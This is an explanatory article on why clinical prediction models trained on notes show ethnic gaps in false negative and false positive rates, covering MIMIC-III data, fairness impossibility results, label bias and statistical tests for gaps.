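# Ethnic differences in the false positive and false negative rates of clinical prediction models trained on clinical notes

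## How a model reads clinical notes and how its errors are counted by group

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to have a condition, or to have a later outcome such as death in hospital or readmission. Many of them use clinical notes, the free text that doctors, nurses and other staff write during care. A model produces a false negative when it fails to flag a patient who has the condition or outcome, and a false positive when it flags a patient who does not. When researchers count these errors separately for each ethnic group, they sometimes find that a model produces more false negatives or more false positives in one group than in another. Such differences can arise without any fault in the model, and in small groups they may be due to chance.

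In a typical case, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a model to predict which intensive care unit (ICU) patients would die in hospital, using only the notes staff wrote during the first 48 hours in the ICU. Their data covered 25,879 adults who stayed longer than 48 hours, of whom 13.8% died. They fitted the model on half of the patients, chose its settings on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter. They left out discharge notes, which would often have revealed the outcome.

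### From text to a score

Clinical notes are hard for people outside the hospital to read. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) quotes one that begins "S/P AVR with 5/10 incisional pain", meaning that the patient has had an aortic valve replacement and rates the pain at the incision as five out of ten. Typos are common, and two writers may record the same finding in different words. A model takes numbers as input, and researchers have converted notes into numbers in three main ways.

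Chen and colleagues counted words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words and described each patient by 10,000 numbers, one per word. Each number is a tf-idf value (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its common form is

tf-idf = (count of the word in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

Because the word "patient" occurs in nearly every note, it gets a value close to zero, while a rarer word like "metastatic" gets a much higher value. A logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This method ignores word order, so "pain, no fever" and "fever, no pain" produce the same input.

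BERT-type encoders keep word order. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and many notes are longer. In *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026), nursing notes average 264 tokens, physicians' notes 752 and discharge summaries 1,623, so an average discharge summary must be split into at least four pieces.

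Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, cut their notes up in this way. To predict death in hospital they used nursing and physician notes from the first 48 hours, started at the end of that period and worked backwards until they had 30 pieces or ran out of text, because they expected later notes to be more informative. Their model produced a probability for each piece, and they merged the results with the formula

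P = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) ÷ (1 + n/c)

where P_max is the highest probability among the pieces, P_mean the average, n the number of pieces and c a constant that they tuned for each task. Suppose that four pieces have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and that c is 2. The maximum is 0.8, the mean is 0.3, and the merged score is (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or about 0.47. With more pieces the score moves towards the mean, so the amount that staff write about a patient can affect the prediction as well as what they write. The model also used the patient's age and three standard severity scores, which means that its errors do not come from the text alone.

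A large language model doesn't need a separate classifier. The user puts the patient's information into a prompt and asks for a prediction. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), for instance, the model compares a patient with two similar cases and then returns a probability of death. The prompt includes a warning that death is rare and that a high probability requires strong evidence, while the prompt for readmission has neutral wording. The warning probably lowers the scores, which would mean fewer false alarms and more missed deaths at any given cut-off.

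### Counting the errors

Every method produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite. Zhang and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 score on patients they had set aside for tuning. F1 is an average (the harmonic mean) of the share of true cases that the model flags and the share of flagged patients who are true cases.

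To count errors, researchers compare the flags with the label, which is the recorded outcome against which they train and judge the model. In the intensive-care example the label is death in hospital. In other studies it is a billing code or a reviewer's verdict. Each patient then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
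| Model does not flag the patient | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells.

- The false negative rate (FNR) is FN ÷ (FN + TP), the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. It equals 1 minus sensitivity, also known as recall.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It equals 1 minus specificity.
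- The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.
- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome.
- The overall error rate, or zero-one loss, is (FP + FN) ÷ all patients. It treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

A gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups. Chen and colleagues report its absolute value, so a reader also needs to know which group has the higher error rate. A model satisfies equalized odds if its FNR and FPR are both equal across groups. Because exact equality is hard to verify or enforce in practice, Chen and colleagues measure how far a model departs from it.

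The overall error rate is not enough. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients and a base rate of 10%, so that in each group 100 patients have the outcome and 900 do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged (TP) | 70 | 40 |
| Cases missed (FN) | 30 | 60 |
| False alarms (FP) | 90 | 60 |
| Correctly not flagged (TN) | 810 | 840 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.067 |
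| PPV | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 12% |

The model makes 120 errors in each group, but it misses 60 of the 100 patients with the outcome in group B and 30 of 100 in group A, a gap of 0.30 in the false negative rate (FNR). Group A has 30 more false alarms, which offset B's 30 extra missed cases in the overall error rate. Because each group has 900 patients without the outcome, those 30 false alarms raise A's false positive rate (FPR) by only about 0.033 relative to B's. The positive predictive value (PPV) is also similar in the two groups, so a doctor who follows up only the flagged patients will find a similar share of true cases in each and will not see the 60 missed patients in B. A model that flagged nobody would have an overall error rate of 10%, lower than the 12% here, but an FNR of 1.

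Two other common measures assess the scores without a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues' model reached 0.81. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a score of 20% have the outcome.

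A model can rank patients well by risk and still misestimate the risk itself. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* examines standard severity scores, which do not use notes. In the same Boston database from which Chen and colleagues drew their patients, the AUC was 0.76 for Hispanic and White patients and 0.75 for Black patients, so the scores ranked patients about equally well in these groups. But they overestimated deaths, with predicted mortality of 11–14% across ethnic groups and observed mortality of 7–13%. Groups with equal AUCs can also have different FNRs. If one group's scores are all somewhat lower, a shared threshold will miss more of its cases even though the ranking within the group is just as good.

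Chen and colleagues describe their model as well calibrated, with Brier scores between 0.06 and 0.11 across the five ethnic groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). It tends to be lower in groups where few patients die, so it is an imperfect check on calibration when death rates differ between groups.

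### The MIMIC-III database

Much of the early research on this subject, including the work of Chen and of Zhang and their colleagues, uses a single database, MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adults admitted to critical care at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8 years, and 11.5% of hospital admissions ended in death. The text includes progress notes, discharge summaries, and reports on electrocardiograms and scans. Researchers anywhere can use the data for free once they have completed a course on protecting research participants and signed an agreement, which is a major reason for the database's popularity.

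Most of the patients are White. Chen and colleagues give the following figures for their sample. The numbers of deaths are calculated from the mortality rates.

| Recorded group | Patients | Share | Died in hospital | Deaths (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 71.0% | 13.4% | 2,463 |
| Other | 3,761 | 14.5% | 18.4% | 692 |
| Black | 2,327 | 9.0% | 10.9% | 254 |
| Hispanic | 832 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 86 |
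| Asian | 583 | 2.3% | 14.2% | 83 |

The FNR is calculated only from the patients who died. With a quarter of the sample held back for testing, the FNRs for Asian and Hispanic patients would each be based on roughly 21 deaths, so both would be very uncertain.

The make-up of the sample also depends on researchers' choices. In the 15,892 records that Zhang and colleagues used to predict death, 80.9% of patients were White and 13.2% died. Dropping the "Other" group from Chen and colleagues' sample would raise its White share from 71% to 83%.

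MIMIC-III is still in use. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) uses its notes to predict readmission, death and length of stay, and to test language models not trained for the task. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, is much larger, with about 364,627 patients and 94,458 ICU stays according to *M3*. But it comes from the same Boston hospital, so a finding that holds in both databases still applies to only one institution.

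### Ethnicity as a recorded category

An error rate for an ethnic group describes the patients whom a hospital has recorded as belonging to that group. Chen and colleagues call the ethnicity in MIMIC-III self-reported, but the database's documentation page, *The admissions table*, does not specify who supplied it. The page states that the entry comes from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers, and warns that the value sometimes changes between two admissions of the same patient.

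Elsewhere in the United States, methods of recording race and ethnicity vary. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* uses records that combine self-report and the registrar's own determination in one field. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes clerks who judge by a patient's surname or appearance, and staff who feel uncomfortable asking. The options also differ. In one project that pooled data on critically ill patients, some hospitals offered more than 100 ethnic subcategories. The federal government revised its standard categories in March 2024, which also makes older and newer data harder to compare.

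Comparisons with self-report suggest that mistakes in recorded race and ethnicity are common and uneven. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites work by Klinger and colleagues in which electronic records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, but correctly classified 98.8% of people who were not Black. For children, *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compares the records of three health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents and guardians. After three stages of matching, race was still wrong for as many as one child in five in one system and one in nine in the other two. If such mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, they mix the groups together and make a true gap in error rates look smaller.

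Ethnicity also appears in the notes. The makers of MIMIC-III removed names, addresses and other identifiers, but Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024), in *C-REACT*, found references to patients' race, country of origin and language in its discharge summaries. These references are in the note writer's words, and the patient may not have supplied the information. A model can therefore pick up ethnicity from the text even when researchers withhold the ethnicity field, as Chen and colleagues did.

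The category "Other" needs care because it can contain people who chose that label, people from groups too small to analyse separately, and people whose ethnicity nobody recorded. A MIMIC-III sample of 13,980 patients in *Improving Equity in Deep Learning Medical Applications with the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm* had 36 racial and ethnic labels, which researchers then have to merge. For MIMIC-IV, Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* shows a combined "Unknown/Other" group of 23,448 patients. Its detailed labels include "unknown" (9,552 patients), "other" (9,391), "unable to obtain" (2,468) and "patient declined to answer" (998).

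Patients with missing ethnicity have a higher risk of death. *Use of Electronic Health Record Data to Evaluate the Impact of Race* (Mundkur, Callaghan and colleagues, 2017) studied MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, and separated 868 "Other" patients from 1,580 whose race was unknown. Of the patients with unknown race, 27.4% died within 30 days, the highest share of any group, and their adjusted odds of death were twice those of White patients. *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality and Use of Machine Learning* (Edhi, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found no known race or ethnicity for 12.56% of 38,578 patients in MIMIC-III. These patients also had higher mortality, and a model that predicted death had a significantly higher false positive rate for them than for patients with a known ethnicity.

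One plausible reason is that some patients arrive too ill to answer questions. The 18.4% mortality in Chen and colleagues' "Other" group, the highest of their five, fits that explanation, but they do not break the group down. A high error rate for "Other" may therefore reflect how sick its members were on admission more than their ethnicity. The notes are of limited help in identifying these patients' ethnicity. When Edhi and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, search the discharge notes of patients with unknown ethnicity, it could assign one to only 10% of them, with nearly 80% accuracy.

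## Why error rates differ between groups: the mathematical results

The outcome a model predicts is rarely equally common in every ethnic group. In the Boston intensive-care data, for example, death rates differed between groups. A difference in base rates between two groups is enough to produce different error rates, even when the model's flags are equally reliable in both.

### How the base rate affects the error rates

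Take a group of N patients with base rate p. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of the patients who have the outcome, and a share FPR of those who do not:

TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

FP = N × (1 − p) × FPR

A given PPV implies (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms for every true positive. Setting FP equal to TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

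Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In the group with a base rate of 10%, it flags 70 of the 100 true cases. Half of all flags are wrong, so it also flags 70 of the other 900 patients, an FPR of 0.078. In the group with a base rate of 20%, it flags 140 of the 200 true cases and 140 of the other 800 patients, an FPR of 0.175. Any model with this PPV and FNR in both groups would have the same difference in FPR at these base rates.

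*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to explain a controversy about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found a higher FPR for Black defendants and a higher FNR for White defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the PPV was the same for both groups. Both findings can be true because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data reoffended.

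### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's result, which follows from the identity, is that two groups with equal PPVs but different base rates cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. The exception is a model that produces no false positives, since its PPV is then 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. A developer can equalize any two of the three measures and let the third differ, but the third can then be much worse for one group. With the PPV held at 0.591, lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the White level would have raised their FNR to about 0.7.

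Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
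- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Let x be the average score of people in a group who have the outcome, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews later work that extends the conflict to a weaker form of calibration.

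These results still allow some combinations of fairness properties. Calibrated scores can have different PPVs across groups, because the PPV averages over all scores above the threshold and one group may have more very high scores than another. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a shared threshold. Applied to COMPAS, their method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. By Chouldechova's identity, the PPV must then differ between the groups. The method selects the most accurate score that meets both requirements, which may be less accurate than the best score without them.

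### One threshold for groups with different risks

Most models use the same threshold for everyone. The following example has two groups of 1,000 patients, a score that is perfectly calibrated in both, and a threshold of 30%.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 5% | 400 (20 cases) | 700 (35 cases) |
| Patients scored 20% | 300 (60 cases) | 200 (40 cases) |
| Patients scored 50% | 300 (150 cases) | 100 (50 cases) |
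| Base rate | 23% | 12.5% |
| FNR | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| PPV | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model flags only the patients scored 50%. Most patients in the lower-risk group have low scores. Few of them have the outcome, but they account for 75 of the group's 125 cases, and the model misses all 75. Because most of the group's scores are low, few of its healthy patients are false positives.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as about 30% of men and 10% of women did. Their model was well calibrated for both, but at a threshold of 0.5 the FPR was 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, while the FNR was 0.388 for men and 0.448 for women. The confidence intervals for the two FNRs overlap, so that difference is less certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in a simulation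 with base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap does not close at any threshold.

The pattern is only a tendency. If the notes were much more informative in the lower-risk group, the model could find a larger share of cases in that group than in the higher-risk group, despite the lower base rate.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked more generally when the best possible model has equal error rates, and found that this depends on how the groups differ. The table gives their results for a model that does not use ethnicity, with "notes" standing for the model's inputs.

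| How the groups differ | Equal calibration guaranteed? | Equal FNR and FPR guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of notes differs, but the same note implies the same risk (covariate shift) | Yes | No |
| The mix of notes is the same, but the same note implies a different risk (outcome shift) | No | No |
| Base rates differ, but cases have similar notes in both groups, and so do non-cases (label shift) | No | Yes |
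| Base rates are equal, but the notes of cases or non-cases differ (presentation shift) | No | No |

Label shift is the one exception, where pneumonia produces the same notes in every group but is more common in one. A model without access to ethnicity will then miss the same share of cases in each group, but it will underestimate the risk in the group where pneumonia is more common. Giving the best possible model access to ethnicity restores calibration in all four situations, but its error rates can then differ between groups in any of them.

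Clinical notes often reveal a patient's ethnicity. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs identify a patient's group almost perfectly, a model without the ethnicity field behaves much like a model with it. So although leaving out the field can equalize error rates under label shift, it may not do so for models trained on clinical notes.

### What the direction of the gaps suggests

If an audit finds that one group has the higher FNR and the other has the higher FPR, these results suggest that the cause is a shift in scores or a difference in base rates. If the same group has the higher rate for both, the model is probably worse at separating cases from non-cases in that group.

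The inference is fairly safe when the same group has both the higher FNR and the higher FPR. Suppose the FNR is 0.4 and the FPR is 0.2 in group A, and they are 0.5 and 0.3 in group B. Raising B's threshold until its FPR is also 0.2 can only increase its FNR, so at the same FPR the model finds a smaller share of B's cases than of A's. Chance or faulty labels could still produce such a result.

Gaps in opposite directions are weaker evidence, because poor information can cause them too. In the example above, if staff wrote less about some patients in the higher-risk group, the model might be unable to distinguish 200 of the patients it scored 50% from the 400 it scored 5%. Of these 600 patients, 120 have the outcome, so a calibrated model would now score them all 20%. It would flag only the 100 patients who still score 50%. The FNR would rise from 0.35 to 0.78 and the FPR would fall from 0.19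 to 0.06, although the base rate had not changed. An auditor who relied on the rule would wrongly attribute these changes to a shift in risk instead of sparse notes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, produced this effect with real data from the COMPAS records. They deliberately made predictions worse for Black defendants by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The FPR for Black defendants fell as the predictions got worse, but it reached the White level only when the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An auditor who finds gaps in opposite directions should therefore also compare the AUC in each group.

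We can test the rule on chest X-ray models. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect several conditions, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The results below are for effusion in MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III.

| | White patients | Black patients |
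|---|---|---|
| Scans labelled with effusion | 27% | 16% |
| FNR | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| FPR | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.91 |

As the rule predicts, the gaps go in opposite directions, the group with the lower base rate has the higher FNR, and the AUC is no worse for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test scans to balance race, age and disease frequency. For the label "no finding", which means the scan shows no disease, this nearly closed the FPR gap, from 0.25 for Black and 0.19 for White patients to 0.21 and 0.20. For effusion, the FPRs barely changed, at 0.16 for Black and 0.22 for White patients. The scores are shifted between the groups, as the rule predicts, but differences in age and disease frequency do not explain all of the shift.

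Researchers disagree about why some groups have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found this pattern in under-served groups for the "no finding" label, for which a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. They called the pattern "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis", since random noise would have raised both rates. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that differences in age and disease frequency produce the same pattern. In one of the datasets, "no finding" applied to 7–9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14–21% of younger women.

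The objection is sound about the cause of the gaps. Their direction rules out pure noise, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is a biased model or a real difference in risk. Whatever the cause, the model missed illness more often in those groups, if the labels are right. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern in a newer type of model trained on images and text together.

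### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues divided the gap itself into parts with different remedies. They imagined training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of patients. For any given patient, the *optimal prediction* is the one with the lowest expected error given the inputs, and the *main prediction* is the majority vote of all the trained models. Three quantities follow:

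- Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the error from a main prediction that differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is the error from individual models that differ from the main prediction.

Their theorem states that a group's expected error rate is the sum of its noise N, bias B and variance V, so that for groups 0 and 1

gap = (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)

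The theorem holds for the overall error rate, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Its terms are weighted averages over patients, and some weights are negative. For instance, variance lowers the error for patients whose main prediction is wrong, because some individual models predict their outcomes correctly by chance.

| Source of the gap | What it means for notes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
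| Noise | One group's notes contain less of the information needed to predict the outcome | Add variables, such as laboratory results |
| Bias | The type of model cannot represent the patterns in one group's notes | Use another model class |
| Variance | The model has seen too few of one group's patients to learn stable weights | Train on more patients |

A model that counts words shows how bias arises. It ignores word order, so it will do worse in a group whose notes contain more negation. Training on more patients would not solve this, but a model that takes word order into account might. Variance matters most for small groups. If a word appears in the notes of only five Asian patients, the weight the model learns for it may depend heavily on what happened to those five.

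To find out whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted the curve

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the income example, the FNR gap between men and women fell by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. With unlimited data they estimated that a gap of about 0.04 in the FNR and 0.08 in the FPR would remain. Their experiment with book reviews is closer to clinical notes, since the model predicted a rating from the words of the review. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated remaining errors were almost identical (0.0013 and 0.0011), which suggests that the gap came from bias and variance and not from noise. Adding reviews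 of books by women did reduce their error, while adding more words as inputs lowered the error overall without narrowing the gap.

No choice of model can remove a gap due to noise without increasing error elsewhere. Suppose that even the best possible model misclassifies 10% of patients in one group and 15% in another. To close the gap, a developer has to obtain better information about the second group or accept 5 percentage points of extra error in the first. Chen and colleagues state in a proposition that, if noise differs between groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only with additional information or with more bias or variance than the optimal model. For a gap in the FNR, the extra errors can instead be false positives. Lowering the threshold for one group finds more of its cases, but past the threshold that minimizes the group's total errors, each additional case found brings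 more than one additional false positive.

Chen and colleagues count a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so their optimal prediction flags a patient only when the risk exceeds 50%. Few patients in a low-risk group reach that level, and the decomposition counts the resulting misses as noise. A large noise term in the FNR can therefore come from a low base rate as well as from uninformative notes.

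The three parts are also hard to measure. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but no method is guaranteed to estimate noise correctly without further assumptions. The problem is worst when there are many inputs, such as 10,000 word frequencies. A developer will learn more by trying the remedies, for example by training on more patients and checking whether the gap shrinks.

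### Errors in the label

The examples so far have assumed that the labels are correct. If doctors diagnose or record a condition less often in one group, some patients who have it will be labeled as not having it. An audit that uses these labels will count the model's correct flags for these patients as false positives and its misses as true negatives.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in a group misuse opioids but the records show only 120 of them. The model flags 70% of true cases, whether recorded or not, and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 other patients. Its true FNR is 0.30 and its true FPR is 0.10. An audit based on the records would still give an FNR of 0.30, because the model flags 84 of the 120 recorded cases, but it would count only 36 of the 60 missed cases. It would also count the 56 flagged patients with unrecorded misuse as false positives, which raises the measured FPR to 136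 ÷ 880, or 0.155.

Now suppose the model has learned the recording habits. It flags only 8 of the 80 patients with unrecorded misuse, because their notes resemble those of unaffected patients. The table compares the results of both models with those for a fully recorded group of the same size.

| | True FNR | FNR in the audit | True FPR | FPR in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recorded group | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
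| Under-recorded group, model finds all cases equally well | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.155 |
| Under-recorded group, model has learned the recording habits | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under-recording makes the model that treats both groups equally appear to have a gap, and it hides the gap in the model that misses over half of the under-recorded group's cases. Bernhardt and colleagues made this argument about the chest X-ray research, where the test data came from the same source as the training data and so shared any bias in its labels. Software extracted those labels from radiologists' reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 when measured against radiologists' own annotations.

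Adding more patients of the same kind would not help, because their labels would have the same fault. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the data the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often choose an outcome that is less prone to biased recording. In a hospital, for example, a model could predict death instead of a billing code for opioid misuse.

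### The dispute over equal error rates

A model usually cannot satisfy every fairness criterion, so researchers disagree about which one matters. The two main options are equalized odds, or calibration with the same threshold for all patients.

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the single threshold. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed case costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a patient is worthwhile when

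risk ≥ c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is a predicted risk of 20%. As long as the harms of each error are the same for everyone, this threshold is best for each patient regardless of ethnicity. Equalizing error rates usually requires moving away from it. In the COMPAS data, with 25% as the best threshold, the least harmful way to equalize the FPR was to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The clinical equivalent would be to follow up a patient with a 20% risk in one group but not a patient with a 30% risk in another. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that common fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse in every relevant way than some available alternative.

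Some clinical researchers have drawn similar conclusions. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites the impossibility results and focuses mainly on calibration. Pfohl and colleagues call equal performance across groups an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect health disparities.

One reply, which Corbett-Davies and Goel concede, is that calibration is too easy to achieve. A bank could score applicants only by their neighbourhood and turn away creditworthy people in poor areas, and its scores could still be calibrated for every ethnic group. Similarly, the model in the sparse-notes example above is perfectly calibrated but misses 78% of cases, which a hospital would not notice if it checked only calibration.

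Another reply is that when people without the outcome receive higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. Chouldechova showed that if courts punish high-risk defendants more severely, the average difference in punishment between Black and White defendants who do not reoffend is proportional to the FPR gap. Similarly, a patient whose illness the model misses has done nothing to warrant the error, and gains little from scores that are accurate on average. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) prefers a criterion related to equalized odds for allocating health resources, but acknowledges that equal error rates may require a model to misestimate one group's risk.

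Chen and colleagues argue that a model can be made fairer without making it less accurate. They consider it unethical to randomize some predictions to equalize error rates in clinical tasks such as severity scoring, and recommend first collecting data on more patients or more variables. Collecting more data is the better starting point when a gap comes from sparse notes or a small sample, because it can reduce errors in one group without adding them in another. It does not settle what to do about a gap that remains because the groups differ in risk.

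The answer for such gaps probably depends on how the hospital uses the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further review, while calibration may matter most for a score that a doctor interprets. The single-threshold argument is also weaker when its assumptions fail, for example if a missed case does more harm in a group whose members are less likely to be diagnosed later.

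A model can meet either criterion and still misjudge patients' risk if its labels are biased. In the opioid example, 20% of the under-recorded group misuse opioids, but the records show 12%. A model that matched the records perfectly would pass a calibration check and still underestimate the group's average risk by 8 percentage points.

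## How to test whether a gap is real

An audit measures error rates in one sample of patients, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. So even if a model's true error rates are the same in two groups, an audit will usually show some gap. The size of these chance gaps depends mainly on how many patients each rate is calculated from. The FNR is calculated only from patients with the outcome, who are often a small part of the group.

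### The uncertainty of a single rate

In Chen and colleagues' intensive-care data, the quarter held out for testing would contain about 21 deaths among Asian patients. If the model missed 6 of them (an invented count), the measured false negative rate would be 0.29, and one more miss would raise it to 0.33.

The simplest confidence interval for a rate p measured on n patients is the Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it runs from 0.09 to 0.48. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* that the Wald interval is unreliable in small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. For example, if the model missed none of the 21 deaths, the interval would run from 0 to 0, as if the FNR were known exactly.

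The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that would be reasonably compatible with the measured one, and it calculates the sampling error from each candidate rate instead of from the measured rate. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formulas are

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z ÷ (1 + z²/n)] × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

If a model misses 6 of 21 deaths, the interval has a centre of 0.32 and a half-width of 0.18, so it runs from 0.14 to 0.50. If it misses none of the 21, the interval runs from 0 to 0.15.

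White patients account for about 616 deaths in the same test quarter. If the model misses 246 of them, the false negative rate is 0.40, with a Wilson interval of 0.36 to 0.44. The interval for Asian patients is nearly five times as wide.

A Bayesian calculation is another option for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wald test when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian interval otherwise. The paper derives this for the share of people who receive a favourable decision, but the same approach works for an FNR. If every FNR is equally plausible before the audit, 6 misses in 21 deaths give a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.50, the same as Wilson's to two decimal places.

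### An interval and a test for the gap

In the example, the FNR is 0.11 higher for White patients. Newcombe's method gives an interval for this gap by combining the two Wilson intervals. If group 1 has rate p₁ and interval l₁ to u₁, and group 2 has rate p₂ and interval l₂ to u₂, then

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

With White patients as group 1, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.27, so the model may miss a much larger share of deaths among White patients or a somewhat larger share among Asian patients. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 21 deaths among Asian patients, so testing on more White patients would hardly narrow the interval.

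A z-test asks how surprising the gap would be if the two true FNRs were equal. It takes three steps:

1. Pool the groups. The model missed 252 of 637 deaths, a rate of 0.396.
2. Calculate the standard error, √(0.396 × 0.604 × (1/21 + 1/616)), which is 0.109.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error. The result is 1.05, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

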